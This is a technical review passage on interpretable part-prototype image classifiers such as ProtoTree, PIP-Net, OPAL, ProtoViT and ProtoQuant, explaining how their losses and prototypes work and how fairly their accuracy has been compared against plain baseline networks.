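The tree starts larger than it needs to be. At height 9, it has 512 leaves and 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves either put their probability on one species or spread it almost evenly over all 200. The nearly even leaves are uninformative, so Nauta and colleagues delete every leaf whose largest probability is at most 0.01 (an even spread gives 0.005). If this removes every leaf in a branch, they also delete the branch's prototypes and the node above it, which no longer has two branches to choose between. About 202 prototypes and 203 leaves remain, or roughly one leaf per species, and accuracy hardly changes.

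The number of classes also sets a minimum tree height. A tree of height 7 has only 128 leaves for 200 bird species, and it was about half as accurate as a tree of height 8. Beyond height 9, adding prototypes no longer improved accuracy on birds.

#### How an absent part decides the answer

In the example that Nauta and colleagues use, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest (present), a black wing (present) and a black stripe near the eye (absent). Suppose the distances at these nodes are 0.1, 0.2 and 2. The calculation would be:

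| Part | Distance | Probability that it is present | Branch taken | Probability of that branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red chest | 0.1 | 0.905 | Present | 0.905 |
| Black wing | 0.2 | 0.819 | Present | 0.819 |
| Black eye stripe | 2 | 0.135 | Absent | 0.865 |

The leaf's weight is the product of the last column, 0.64. If the photograph had contained a close match for the eye stripe, at a distance of 0.1, the weight would have fallen to 0.07 and the path would have led away from the tanager. The chest and wing matches narrow down the candidates, and the absence of the stripe determines which of the remaining ones is chosen.

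That last step is reasoning by elimination, which ProtoPNet's last layer is meant to avoid. The user sees a picture of an eye stripe that the bird does not have. The distance to the prototype would also be large if a twig hid the eye, the bird faced away or the picture was blurred. With the greedy method, "absent" means that no latent patch came within about 0.69 of the prototype, since exp(−0.69) is about 0.5.

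Rymarczyk and colleagues criticise this kind of reasoning when they argue for ProtoPool. A tree might classify a bird as a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, but many other species lack them too. The problem is worse for a photograph that contains no bird. Every node could give "absent" and the photograph would still reach a leaf labelled with a species, because the leaf weights always add up to 1.

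Negative evidence does keep the explanation short. A path on the bird dataset has 8.3 decisions on average, and never more than nine. Someone investigating a mistake can follow the path to the node where it went wrong. But a single wrong turn can rule out the correct species, whereas in a weighted sum other parts can make up for one bad match.

Nauta and colleagues also found that prototypes near the top of the tree were sometimes less clear than those near the bottom. They suggest this is because a single patch there has to split a large and varied group of species in two. Other prototypes showed background. One tree used a green leaf to distinguish a gray catbird from a black tern, which usually appears against sky or water in the training photographs. Such shortcuts are easy to find by inspecting the tree, but its design doesn't prevent them.

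ProtoTree still ties each prototype to a training patch, but it projects the prototypes onto patches only once, after training. By then, the average distance from a prototype to its nearest patch was already about 0.002, so the projection had almost no effect on accuracy.

### PIP-Net: a short scoring sheet

Reducing the number of prototypes can make a single prototype represent unrelated things. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *PIP-Net* with cartoons of children who are happy when the picture contains the sun or a dog. Earlier models encourage images of the same class to share prototypes, so a model with few prototypes could use one for both the sun and the dog. It would classify the pictures correctly, but people would not understand why it treats the two as similar.

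PIP-Net first learns which patches look alike, without using the class labels, and then learns to classify. With ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional backbone, each cell of the feature map holds 768 numbers, one for each prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. A softmax makes the numbers in a cell add up to 1, and Nauta and colleagues interpret each number as the probability that the cell shows the corresponding prototype. A prototype's presence score is its highest value in any cell of the photograph's feature map, between 0 and 1.

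#### Training two views to agree

The training data consist of pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. In *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), the researchers explain that they first rotate, shift or shear the photograph, then make two versions of the result with different colour, brightness or sharpness. They crop each version only slightly, so a given cell shows nearly the same piece of the bird in both. The alignment loss rewards the network for assigning the two cells to the same prototype:

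L_A = −(1/HW) Σ log(z′ · z″)

H and W are the height and width of the feature map, and z′ and z″ are the lists of probabilities for the same cell in the two views. The dot product multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results. If both lists give probability 1 to the same prototype, the product is 1 and the loss is zero. If both split the probability equally between the same two prototypes, the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the lists are identical. The loss therefore also pushes each patch towards a single prototype.

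A network could satisfy this loss by assigning every patch in every photograph to one prototype. A second term prevents that:

L_T = −(1/D) Σ_d log(tanh(Σ_b p_b,d) + ε)

D is the number of prototypes, p_b,d is the presence score of prototype d in photograph b, and the inner sum runs over a small batch of training photographs. The constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Because tanh rises quickly from 0 and levels off at 1, the loss is large for a prototype that appears nowhere in the batch, but almost the same for one that appears three times as for one that appears ten times. Prototypes can therefore still represent rare parts.

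#### Adding up only positive evidence

PIP-Net starts learning to classify after ten epochs, when its training objective adds an ordinary classification loss, L_C (weight 2), to L_A (weight 5) and L_T (weight 2). To score a class, the model multiplies each prototype's presence score by that class's weight for the prototype and sums the results. The weights cannot be negative. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which describes a PIP-Net set up for chest X-rays, says this constraint is meant to support reasoning from cases, where a prototype can only add evidence for a class.

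To keep the scoring sheet short, training converts each class score s to log(s² + 1) before applying the softmax. Nauta and colleagues give an example with scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax assigns 98.3% to the second class, so lowering the other two scores barely reduces the loss. With the conversion, each probability is proportional to s² + 1, and the second class gets about 85%. Removing the weights that produced the other scores can then reduce the loss further.

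On birds, more than 99% of the weights are zero after training. Of the 768 possible prototypes, 495 keep at least one positive weight, and each species uses roughly five. The builder sets only the upper limit, and training determines how many prototypes remain in use.

#### Abstaining when nothing matches

At test time, PIP-Net drops both the conversion and the softmax and outputs the plain scores. If no relevant prototype is present, every class scores close to zero, which a user can take as a sign that the image is unlike anything in the training data. PIP-Net can also give high scores to two classes when the photograph contains two animals. ProtoPNet's softmax always produces probabilities that add up to 1.

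Nauta and colleagues tested this by setting a threshold for each class that accepted 95% of the familiar images. A network trained on cats and dogs then wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. The network can abstain, but it isn't guaranteed to, because the softmax in each cell must distribute a total of 1 among the prototypes even when the cell shows something unfamiliar. The scores stay low only if that total is spread thinly or goes to prototypes with no weight.

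Relying on positive evidence is awkward when a class is defined by what is missing. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for bone fractures that learned a prototype for "no fracture" located in a region where fractures often occur, so it had to treat healthy bone as positive evidence for that class.

PIP-Net typically fails by learning prototypes that people cannot name. Its prototypes correspond to single bird parts more consistently than those of earlier models, but *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter prototypes that don't represent a clear concept. Agreement between two views ensures that small changes to a patch do not alter its prototype, but it does not ensure that all the patches assigned to a prototype share one recognisable feature.

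PIP-Net also has no projection step, so no single training patch defines a prototype. Software illustrates each prototype with the ten patches that score highest for it. If a prototype is rare, fewer than ten patches may match it well, and weaker matches fill the remaining places. Showing the score beside each patch would help users tell strong matches from weak ones.

### Comparing the explanations

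Counting the prototypes a user must read per prediction can exaggerate the differences between designs. Nauta and colleagues list 2,000 for ProtoPNet, 202 for ProtoPool and 10 for PIP-Net, but they count a PIP-Net prototype only if its presence score exceeds 0.1 and apply no cutoff to the other two. Counting only prototypes for the predicted species gives 10 for ProtoPNet, at most 10 for ProtoPool and 4 for PIP-Net.

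A shorter explanation is not necessarily clearer. Nauta and colleagues found that, among the designs before PIP-Net, those with more prototypes tended to have prototypes that kept more consistently to a single body part. The number of prototypes cannot be the only cause, because ProtoPool and ProtoTree have 202 each but differ considerably on this measure. Sharing prototypes has not ended the repetition either. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues still describe the prototypes in such networks as usually repetitive and redundant.

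For someone who has to defend individual decisions, PIP-Net offers the shortest list of positive evidence. ProtoTree suits a user who wants to retrace each step and can accept a prototype's absence as evidence. ProtoPool is better if every prototype must be a real training patch and the explanation must rest on what is present in the image. The table gives the figures for the 200 bird species.

| Design | Prototypes in total | Prototypes to read per decision | Shared between species? | Uses negative evidence? | Tied to a training patch? |
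|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 before pruning | 10 for the predicted species, 2,000 for all | No | Little, through leftover negative weights | Yes |
| ProtoPShare | 400 to 1,000 | Up to 10 for the predicted species, 400 to 1,000 for all | Yes | Little, as in ProtoPNet | Yes |
| ProtoPool | 202 | Up to 10 for the predicted species, 202 for all | Yes | Very little, as weights for other species start at 0 | Yes |
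| ProtoTree | About 202 | 8.3 on average, 9 at most | Yes, through shared branches | Yes, at every "absent" branch | Yes |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 495 | 4 for the predicted species, 10 for all | Yes | No | No, shown by its best-matching patches |

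## Choosing the feature space and whether to retrain the backbone

Prototype collapse can still occur with fewer prototypes, because those that remain can all represent the same part, such as the head. Several designers have tried to prevent collapse by changing the geometry of the space that features and prototypes share.

### Setting prototypes at right angles

TesNet (Transparent Embedding Space Network, 2021) compares vectors by direction instead of distance. Its similarity score is the cosine of the angle between a latent patch and a prototype, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2022) describes two further changes that TesNet makes to the loss. One pushes the prototypes of each class towards right angles with one another. The other separates the subspaces of different classes, where a class's subspace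 is the set of all weighted sums of its prototypes.

The prototypes within a class can all be orthogonal to each other, but the prototypes across all classes cannot. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually orthogonal vectors, and ProtoPNet uses 2,000 prototypes for birds.

Orthogonal prototypes can still highlight the same region. Suppose the feature vector for a patch showing a bird's head is at 45° to each of two orthogonal prototypes, so its cosine similarity to both is 0.71. If no other patch is more similar to either prototype, both will highlight the head.

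Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that penalties such as TesNet's are too weak, because the classification loss itself drives prototypes of the same class together. They base this on neural collapse, a pattern late in the training of ordinary classifiers in which the features of each class move towards their average and the class averages spread out at equal angles. If every patch of every scarlet tanager ended up with the same feature vector, all the tanager prototypes would move to that vector too, resulting in prototype collapse.

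Their remedy makes it impossible for a class's prototypes to merge. The prototypes must always be orthonormal, meaning that they are at right angles and have length 1. Mathematicians call the set of all such groups of vectors a Stiefel manifold. An ordinary gradient step would leave this set, so the training procedure corrects the prototypes after every step to make them orthonormal again. The score for a class is:

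class score = Σₖ σₖ · max(patches f) (uₖ · f)²

Here uₖ is a prototype and σₖ is its nonnegative weight. A penalty shrinks the weights and sets small ones to exactly zero, which removes their prototypes. Each class starts with ten prototypes, but most bird photographs end up using three and most car photographs four.

Orthonormality does not determine what each prototype represents. If the prototypes are weighted equally, the sum of a patch's squared products with them stays the same when they rotate within their subspace. A 45° rotation could therefore turn a head prototype and a wing prototype into two mixtures of head and wing. Jia and colleagues add two loss terms to discourage this. One favours prototypes that respond in a small area, and the other penalises overlap between prototypes' heat maps.

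The evidence that orthonormal prototypes help is stronger than the evidence that they do so by countering neural collapse. On birds, removing the orthonormality constraint lowered a score for how reliably each prototype matches the same body part from 76.8 to 65.0. But neural collapse normally describes one vector per image, averaged over the feature map. That average can be the same for every tanager even if the head and wing patches differ. If the patches did become identical, orthonormal prototypes would not help, because each prototype would score the same everywhere in the image.

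Squaring the product also means that a patch pointing in exactly the opposite direction to a prototype scores as highly as a perfect match. Anyone using this method should check the sign of uₖ · f before telling a user that the patch looks like the prototype.

### OPAL: fixing the prototypes before training

When a network learns its features and prototypes together, each has to adapt to changes in the other. Carretero and colleagues avoid this by fixing the prototypes in advance. OPAL gives each of C classes m prototype slots, for a total of K = C · m. With 200 bird species and five slots each, K is 1,000. A photograph passes through the network as follows:

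1. The backbone produces a feature map. An added layer turns the vector in each cell (u, v) into K numbers, Gₖ(u, v), one for each slot.
2. A softmax makes the slots compete within each cell: Aₖ(u, v) = exp(Gₖ(u, v)) / Σⱼ exp(Gⱼ(u, v)).
3. Each slot keeps its highest value in any cell: sₖ = max Aₖ(u, v).
4. The network scales the list of K scores to length 1: z = s / ‖s‖.
5. Each class c has a fixed anchor, a_c = (p_c,1 + … + p_c,m) / √m, and its score is −‖z − a_c‖. The class with the nearest anchor wins.

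Each prototype p_c,j is a list of K numbers with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Since z and the anchors all have length 1, ‖z − a_c‖² = 2 − 2(z · a_c). The product z · a_c is the sum of the class's own slot scores divided by √m · ‖s‖, and this divisor is the same for every class. OPAL therefore predicts the class whose five slot scores have the largest sum, which makes the explanation easy to read.

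The softmax and the anchor together discourage collapse. The K values in a cell add up to 1, so a cell cannot have high values for two slots. The anchor favors spreading a class's evidence over all its slots. If that evidence has a fixed length r within z, its product with the anchor is r when it is spread evenly over five slots, but only 0.45r when it is all in one.

Carretero and colleagues measured collapse on a scale from 0%, where a class's five slots peak in five different cells, to 100%, where they all peak in one. On birds, the average was 1.7% with the softmax and 77.3% without it. Without the softmax, then, the five slots peaked in only about two distinct cells on average, even though the prototypes were still orthonormal. But the measure counts neighbouring cells as different, so even with a low score, several slots could peak on the same large head.

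OPAL trains in a single stage with ordinary cross-entropy and needs no warm-up, projection or extra loss terms, which removes many of ProtoPNet's settings. In the published loss, distances between z and the anchors can only range from 0 to √2, so with 200 classes the softmax never gives the correct class a probability above about 2%, even for a perfect match. The ranking is still valid, but these probabilities are not a measure of confidence.

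#### What "that" refers to

In ProtoPNet, "this looks like that" describes a comparison with a patch of a particular training photograph. An OPAL prototype only marks a position in a list and contains no visual information, so everything the network has learned about a tanager's chest is in the backbone and the added layer. Carretero and colleagues prove that any orthonormal set of K non-negative prototypes in this space must be the coordinate axes in some order.

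The software illustrates a slot with the patches where it responds most strongly in other photographs of the predicted class, so the explanation is more accurately described as "this patch triggers the same detector as those patches." The detectors need not be orthogonal. With the ConvNeXt-tiny backbone, each cell holds 768 numbers, so 1,000 detectors cannot all be orthogonal to one another.

In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) object to methods that skip projection, because a learned vector can be arbitrarily far from every training patch, and even the nearest patch may then be a poor picture of what the vector represents. This objection is weaker against OPAL, because the slot's value for each displayed patch shows whether that patch triggers the detector. But a few examples cannot show everything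 that would trigger it. Ma and colleagues accept one alternative to projection, ProtoConcept, which treats each prototype as a ball in feature space and illustrates it with the training patches inside the ball.

### Letting the pieces of a part move

When a bird turns, its head and neck change position relative to each other. A prototype that covers a rigid rectangle cannot adjust to this change. Donnelly and colleagues' Deformable ProtoPNet therefore builds each prototype from four or nine smaller vectors, called prototypical parts, which can shift separately.

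For a prototype with nine parts, the network scales each part and each latent patch to length 1/3. The similarity at each centre is the sum of the dot products between the parts and the patches they are compared with, which equals the average of nine cosine similarities. The network tries every position in the feature map as the centre and keeps the highest similarity.

A small additional network takes the feature map and predicts how far each part should move. For nine parts, it outputs 18 numbers at every centre, a vertical and a horizontal shift for each part. These shifts depend on the photograph and the centre but not on the prototype, so the upper-left part of every prototype gets the same shift rather than moving to wherever it matches best.

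The shifts can be fractions of a cell, so the network has to blend the vectors of neighbouring patches. Ordinary averaging would shorten the blended vector. The average of two orthogonal vectors of equal length, for example, is only 71% as long as either one, which would lower the similarity score for reasons unrelated to how the image looks. Donnelly and colleagues instead average the squares of the vectors' entries and take the square root, which preserves the length.

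They also add an angular margin during training, which makes prototypes of the wrong classes appear closer to the image features than they are. If such a prototype is at 60° to the features, its similarity is 0.50. A 6° margin reduces the angle used in training to 54°, which raises the similarity to 0.59. The network then has to push the wrong prototypes further away to reach the same loss, which widens the gap between classes.

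#### ProtoViT and vision transformers

ProtoViT, by Ma and colleagues, brings movable prototype parts to vision transformers, which cut a photograph into small squares and represent each as a vector called a token. Deformable ProtoPNet's shifts do not suit vision transformers because they can land at fractional positions, where there are no tokens. Ma and colleagues also find that the parts of a deformable prototype often fail to form a coherent whole.

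A ProtoViT prototype has K sub-prototypes, which the network matches to tokens one at a time:

1. Find the sub-prototype and token with the highest cosine similarity, and pair them.
2. Remove both from consideration.
3. Look for the next pair only among tokens within a set distance of the last one chosen.
4. Repeat until every sub-prototype has a token.

The procedure is quick, but it doesn't always find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose sub-prototype A has similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 to two tokens, and B has 0.88 and 0.20. The procedure pairs A with the first token, which leaves B with the second, for a total of 1.10. The opposite pairing would give 1.73.

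Some parts need fewer pieces than others, so each sub-prototype has a learned switch that turns it off if it adds little to accuracy or does not fit with the others. The network adds up the remaining similarities and multiplies the sum by K divided by the number of sub-prototypes still on, so that smaller prototypes are not at a disadvantage. If K = 4 and the three remaining similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2. ProtoViT then projects the sub-prototypes onto tokens from training photographs, as ProtoPNet does.

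#### Does a token represent its own region?

In a vision transformer, each layer's self-attention mixes information from all the tokens into every token. After several layers, the token at the position of the head may also carry information about the wing or the branch, and ordinary classification training doesn't require it to keep representing its own square. A convolutional layer mixes only neighbouring cells, so information spreads more slowly, although after many layers a cell can still depend on a large area. Carretero and colleagues rely on this locality and leave transformers to future work.

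ProtoViT deliberately mixes information from the whole image into the tokens it compares with prototypes. Before the comparison, it subtracts the transformer's class token, which summarises the entire photograph, from every other token. Ma and colleagues intended this to make distinctive regions stand out, and found that accuracy drops substantially without the class token. But changing the background can change the class token, and therefore the vector that the network compares with a prototype of a head.

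Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, tested one prototype method on both kinds of backbone by altering pixels outside the highlighted regions. The highlighted box moved more on a transformer (a score of 20.3) than on a convolutional network (11.7), but the similarity scores changed less on the transformer (by 0.07 compared with 6.80). Locality also varies among convolutional models, since ProtoPNet scored 24.0 for box movement on the same test. Janusz and colleagues attribute the movement to inaccurate methods of drawing the box, but even if they are right, users cannot rely on the box to show where the evidence is.

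### Learning prototypes on a frozen backbone

The methods so far retrain the backbone together with the prototype layer. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, point out that this makes it impossible to tell whether good prototypes come from the prototype method or from changes to the backbone. They keep a transformer frozen and cluster its patch features from endoscopy images into 5 to 15 prototypes per class. The classifier applies rules with conditions such as "if the similarity to this abnormal prototype is high". They warn that the labels in their classification data apply to whole images, so normal tissue in an abnormal image also counts as abnormal and can influence the prototypes.

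Training is also faster with a frozen backbone. In Janusz and colleagues' tests on bird images, an epoch took 11.5 seconds with a frozen backbone and 22.0 seconds with full training.

Their method, ProtoQuant, first learns a codebook, a list of vectors that each stand for a group of similar patches. The rule of thumb is ten codes per class, shared among all the classes, so a bird model starts with about 2,000. Training assigns every patch feature z to the code c with the highest cosine similarity, then moves the codes to reduce the average squared distance:

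codebook loss = (1/N) Σ ‖z − c(z)‖²

The features stay fixed and the loss ignores the class labels. In the second stage, ProtoQuant replaces the original classification layer with one that resembles PIP-Net's. For each cell (i, j), it calculates how strongly the patch matches each code m:

p_ij(m) = exp(cos(z_ij, c_m) / α) / Σₙ exp(cos(z_ij, c_n) / α)

The rest follows PIP-Net. Max pooling keeps each code's highest value across all cells, and non-negative weights, trained with cross-entropy, turn these values into class scores.

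The softmax has to be sharp to concentrate a patch's weight on a few codes. If two codes have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, dividing by α = 0.1 makes the first 55 times as strong as the second. Janusz and colleagues print a formula that multiplies by α instead, which would make the first only 1.04 times as strong. They state in their appendix that smaller values of α give a sharper result, and they set α to 0.1, so they probably intended division. This is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

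Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as grounded in the training data. The loss pulls each code towards the centre of a group of real patches, but that centre may not match any single patch. Software illustrates each code with the training patches nearest to it. Adding ProtoPNet's projection step after the first stage would tie each code to one patch, but could reduce accuracy.

ProtoQuant's backbone may already have adapted to birds before it was frozen. The method starts from a complete classifier, and on birds the researchers use that classifier's existing layer to check the codebook, but they do not explain how they trained the classifier. If its backbone had already adapted to birds, the time saved per epoch does not account for that earlier training.

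### Splitting up a trained classifier

ProtoQuant replaces the classification layer, so its predictions can differ from the original model's. Two other methods keep the original predictions exactly. They rely on the fact that many classifiers average the feature map over its cells and multiply the result by a vector v for each class. Both operations are linear, so splitting v into any set of vectors that sum to v also splits the class score into contributions that sum to the score.

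Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, split each class vector into a few prototypes:

1. Collect the patch features of many training images of the class, and apply non-negative matrix factorisation. This approximates every patch as a sum of a few basic vectors, with no negative numbers anywhere. Since nothing can cancel out, the basic vectors tend to represent parts.
2. Find the multiples of these vectors whose sum comes closest to v.
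3. Calculate the residual, the part of v that the sum fails to reproduce.
4. Divide the residual among the prototypes, keeping the heat map of each added piece similar to that of the prototype it joins.

The finished prototypes add up to v exactly, so the class score does not change. However, the residual may be large, because v has 512 numbers with a ResNet34 backbone, and a handful of basic vectors can reproduce only a small range of such vectors. Much of the score would then come from the fourth step instead of the parts found in the first. Reporting the residual's length relative to v would show how serious this problem is.

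*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) recombines the channels of the feature map instead. Each cell of the map holds a vector with one number per channel, and a trained classifier usually spreads a visual feature over many channels. EPIC multiplies the vector in every cell by a matrix U and the classification weights A by its inverse, U⁻¹, so the two operations cancel out.

For example, suppose a patch has two channels with values (3, 4) and the class weights are (1, 2), which gives a score of 3 + 8 = 11. A rotation can turn the patch into (0, 5) and the weights into (−0.4, 2.2). The score is still 11, but the patch now activates only one channel.

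EPIC trains U to increase this concentration, which it measures as purity. A channel's purity in an image is its value in the cell where it is strongest, divided by the length of that cell's whole vector. In the example, the second channel's purity rises from 4/5 to 1. Training adjusts only U, for 20 epochs, and every two epochs it updates the list of images that best represent each channel.

To explain a prediction, EPIC selects the channels that contribute most to the predicted class and shows five training images for each. It leaves out negative contributions, so the contributions shown may not add up to the class score. Each contribution also comes from the average over the whole feature map, while the highlighted box marks only part of the map. Max pooling would tie each contribution to a single cell, but U and its inverse would no longer cancel.

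The word "prototype" therefore has several meanings:

| Method | What a prototype is | Equal to features from a training image? | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel-manifold method | A vector orthogonal to the others in its class | No | Retrained |
| OPAL | A fixed position in the output | No | Retrained |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | Four or nine movable vectors | Yes | Retrained |
| ProtoViT | A variable number of movable vectors | Yes | Retrained |
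| ProtoQuant | The centre of a group of patches | Not necessarily | Frozen |
| Post-hoc part-prototypes | A portion of a trained class vector | No | Frozen |
| EPIC | A recombined channel | No | Frozen |

### Are exact decompositions interpretable by design?

Post-hoc part-prototypes and EPIC preserve accuracy by construction. If they also count as interpretable by design, they achieve the interpretability Rudin hoped for without losing accuracy.

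There is a good case that these explanations are faithful to the original network. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation does not apply, because there is no second model. The contributions add up to the original class score, and the rewritten network can replace the original one. Tan and colleagues argue that their explanations are more faithful than those of earlier part-prototype networks, because they include every cell that affects the score and the cells' contributions sum to the total. ProtoPNet uses only the best-matching cell for each prototype, yet its heat map also highlights cells that had no effect. Their argument concerns cells of the feature map, so it does not settle whether a cell represents the pixels at the same position.

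The argument against this is that an exact sum is too easy to obtain. Splitting v into three identical thirds would also preserve every prediction, as would multiplying the features by a random invertible matrix and undoing it afterwards, but neither would explain anything. One classifier has infinitely many exact decompositions, and its predictions give no reason to prefer one that shows heads and wings. Li and colleagues make a similar complaint about conflicting post-hoc explanations.

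Carretero and colleagues add that such methods "explain a representation they cannot reshape". If the backbone represents a red chest and a red background the same way, no choice of U will separate them. ProtoQuant has the same limitation, but it uses only the patches' similarity to the codes to make predictions, so a poor codebook can lower its accuracy. A poor choice of U leaves EPIC's accuracy unchanged.

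The case against is stronger on the point that matters to users, because the division into parts comes from a separate procedure applied after training. The sums are still faithful to the model's arithmetic, so "exact post-hoc explanation" is the better description. These methods remain useful for a deployed classifier that nobody can retrain. To test how arbitrary the parts are, a builder can repeat the factorisation, or the training of U, from several random starting points and check whether the same prototypes return.

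## Measuring the accuracy cost against a fair baseline

Exact decompositions such as EPIC leave a classifier's accuracy unchanged. Every other design can lose accuracy, and the loss depends heavily on which plain network researchers compare it with. In the figures below, a negative loss is a gain in accuracy.

### ProtoPNet's results in 2019

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with plain networks on cropped bird photographs, using six backbones. ProtoPNet was more accurate by 1.5 percentage points on VGG16 and 2.9 on VGG19. It was less accurate on the other four, by between 0.3 points (DenseNet-121) and 3.5 points (ResNet-152). Averaged over all six, it was about 0.8 points less accurate. On cars, the two kinds of network differed by at most 3 points.

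On uncropped photographs, single ProtoPNets reached only 72.7% (VGG19), 74.4% (DenseNet-121) and 75.7% (DenseNet-161) accuracy. Summing the three networks' outputs gave 80.8%. The main results include no plain versions of the same networks on uncropped photographs, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost there by using prototypes.

Among the plain networks in that table, ResNet-152 scored 81.5%, below the 82.3% of the much smaller ResNet-34. A deeper network of the same family usually does at least as well when trained properly, so some of these baselines were probably weaker than they needed to be.

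Later results support this suspicion. Tan and colleagues needed trained classifiers to split into prototypes, and they trained their own instead of relying on the 2019 figures. Their training procedure was simple: 100 epochs of gradient descent, a learning rate that fell tenfold every 30 epochs, and mirror images as the only augmentation. Their method preserves every prediction, so the accuracies they report are those of the plain networks. The table compares both generations of baseline with the 2019 ProtoPNet results, with all accuracies given as percentages on birds.

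| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Plain network, 2019 | Cost | Plain network, 2024 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | −1.5 | Not tested | |
| VGG19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | −2.9 | 81.2 | 3.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 3.1 | 82.3 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 3.5 | 86.2 | 8.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 0.3 | 84.1 | 3.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 2.1 | 85.9 | 5.8 |

Of the five backbones that both groups tested, ResNet-34 had the same baseline accuracy in both sets of results, but the other four baselines rose by 3.6 to 6.1 points. The average accuracy loss across the five increased from 1.2 to 4.8 points, and ProtoPNet's gain on VGG19 became a loss.

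The larger figure is not a fair estimate either, because it compares newly trained plain networks with prototype networks from five years earlier. Tan and colleagues do not mention cropping in their recipe. If they used whole photographs, cropping would probably have raised their baselines further.

Some later designs come much closer to the accuracy of the same plain networks. Tan and colleagues list published accuracies for several of them on these five backbones, and the average loss is 12.8 points for ProtoTree, 3.2 for ProtoPool, 2.6 for Deformable ProtoPNet and 0.7 for TesNet. TesNet beats the plain network on three of the five, although it loses 3.5 points on ResNet-152. The loss against a decent baseline can therefore be small, depending on the design.

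### One backbone, two baselines

Baseline accuracy can differ widely between papers even when the backbone is the same. In 2026, Carretero and colleagues reported 84.2% for a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny on birds, while Janusz and colleagues reported 88.4%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 72.6% and 84.5%, a gap of almost 12 points.

Gaps of this size can reverse a conclusion. The next table compares three part-prototype networks with each baseline in turn.

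| Network | Backbone | Accuracy on birds | Against the baseline in the OPAL paper | Against the baseline in the ProtoQuant paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | Gains 0.1 | Loses 4.1 |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | Gains 1.4 | Loses 2.8 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% | Gains 3.4 | Loses 0.8 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 82.0% | Gains 9.4 | Loses 2.5 |
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 80.8% | Gains 8.2 | Loses 3.7 |
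| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 82.5% | Gains 9.9 | Loses 2.0 |

Every network gains accuracy against one baseline and loses accuracy against the other. The same is true of OPAL with ConvNeXt-Tiny on the other three datasets that the papers share. It gains 2.5 points on cars, 1.6 on dogs and 0.5 on flowers against the baselines in its own paper, but would lose 2.1, 5.1 and 1.0 points respectively against those in the ProtoQuant paper.

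Subtracting one paper's result from another paper's baseline illustrates the problem, but it does not measure the cost. The two groups trained their networks differently, and OPAL might also score higher with the other group's recipe. The main differences are these:

| | OPAL paper | ProtoQuant paper |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 epochs | 30 epochs for each of two stages |
| Learning rate | Fixed at 0.0001 | Chosen by a search; rises for five epochs, then decays |
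| Images per training step | 64 | 1,024 |
| Augmentation | One random alteration per image, plus mirror images | The same, plus random crops, MixUp and CutMix |
| Label smoothing | Not mentioned | 0.1 |
| Choice of final checkpoint | Lowest loss on a held-out fifth of the training images | Highest validation accuracy |
| Birds cropped to the box? | Yes | Not stated |

MixUp blends two training photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. All three make it harder for a network to memorise its training images, which matters when there are only about 30 per species. Janusz and colleagues describe one training recipe for all their models and don't say separately how they trained the plain ones.

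Two of the differences may have made the ProtoQuant figures look better than they should. First, Carretero and colleagues held out 20% of the training photographs for validation, which probably lowered the accuracy of both OPAL and its baselines. Second, Janusz and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation accuracy and report results on a "validation subset". If those were the same images, the results are slightly too high. But choosing the best of 30 successive checkpoints would probably add only a few tenths of a point, which is too little to explain a gap of 4 or 12 points.

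The baselines in the OPAL paper show the same warning sign as ProtoPNet's. On birds, plain ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Base scored 81.7% and 82.1%, both below the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny. On cars, ConvNeXt-Base scored almost 6 points below ConvNeXt-Tiny. On dogs, accuracy rose with network size, as expected. The fixed learning rate evidently did not suit every combination of network and dataset.

Carretero and colleagues trained OPAL and the plain networks in exactly the same way. This controls for many things, but the same settings may not suit both equally well. OPAL's fixed anchors and unit-length vectors change the size of the gradients and therefore the best learning rate, so a setting that works well for OPAL could leave a plain network undertrained.

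The OPAL results fit this explanation. With ResNet-50, OPAL gains 12.4 points on cars and 8.2 on birds over the OPAL paper's plain networks, which score 17.1 and 11.9 points lower than those in the ProtoQuant paper. On flowers, both papers report 92.8% for plain ResNet-50, and OPAL scores 0.1 points lower. OPAL may well be easier to train than a plain network under a crude recipe, which would be useful, but that would not show that it is more accurate than a well-trained plain network.

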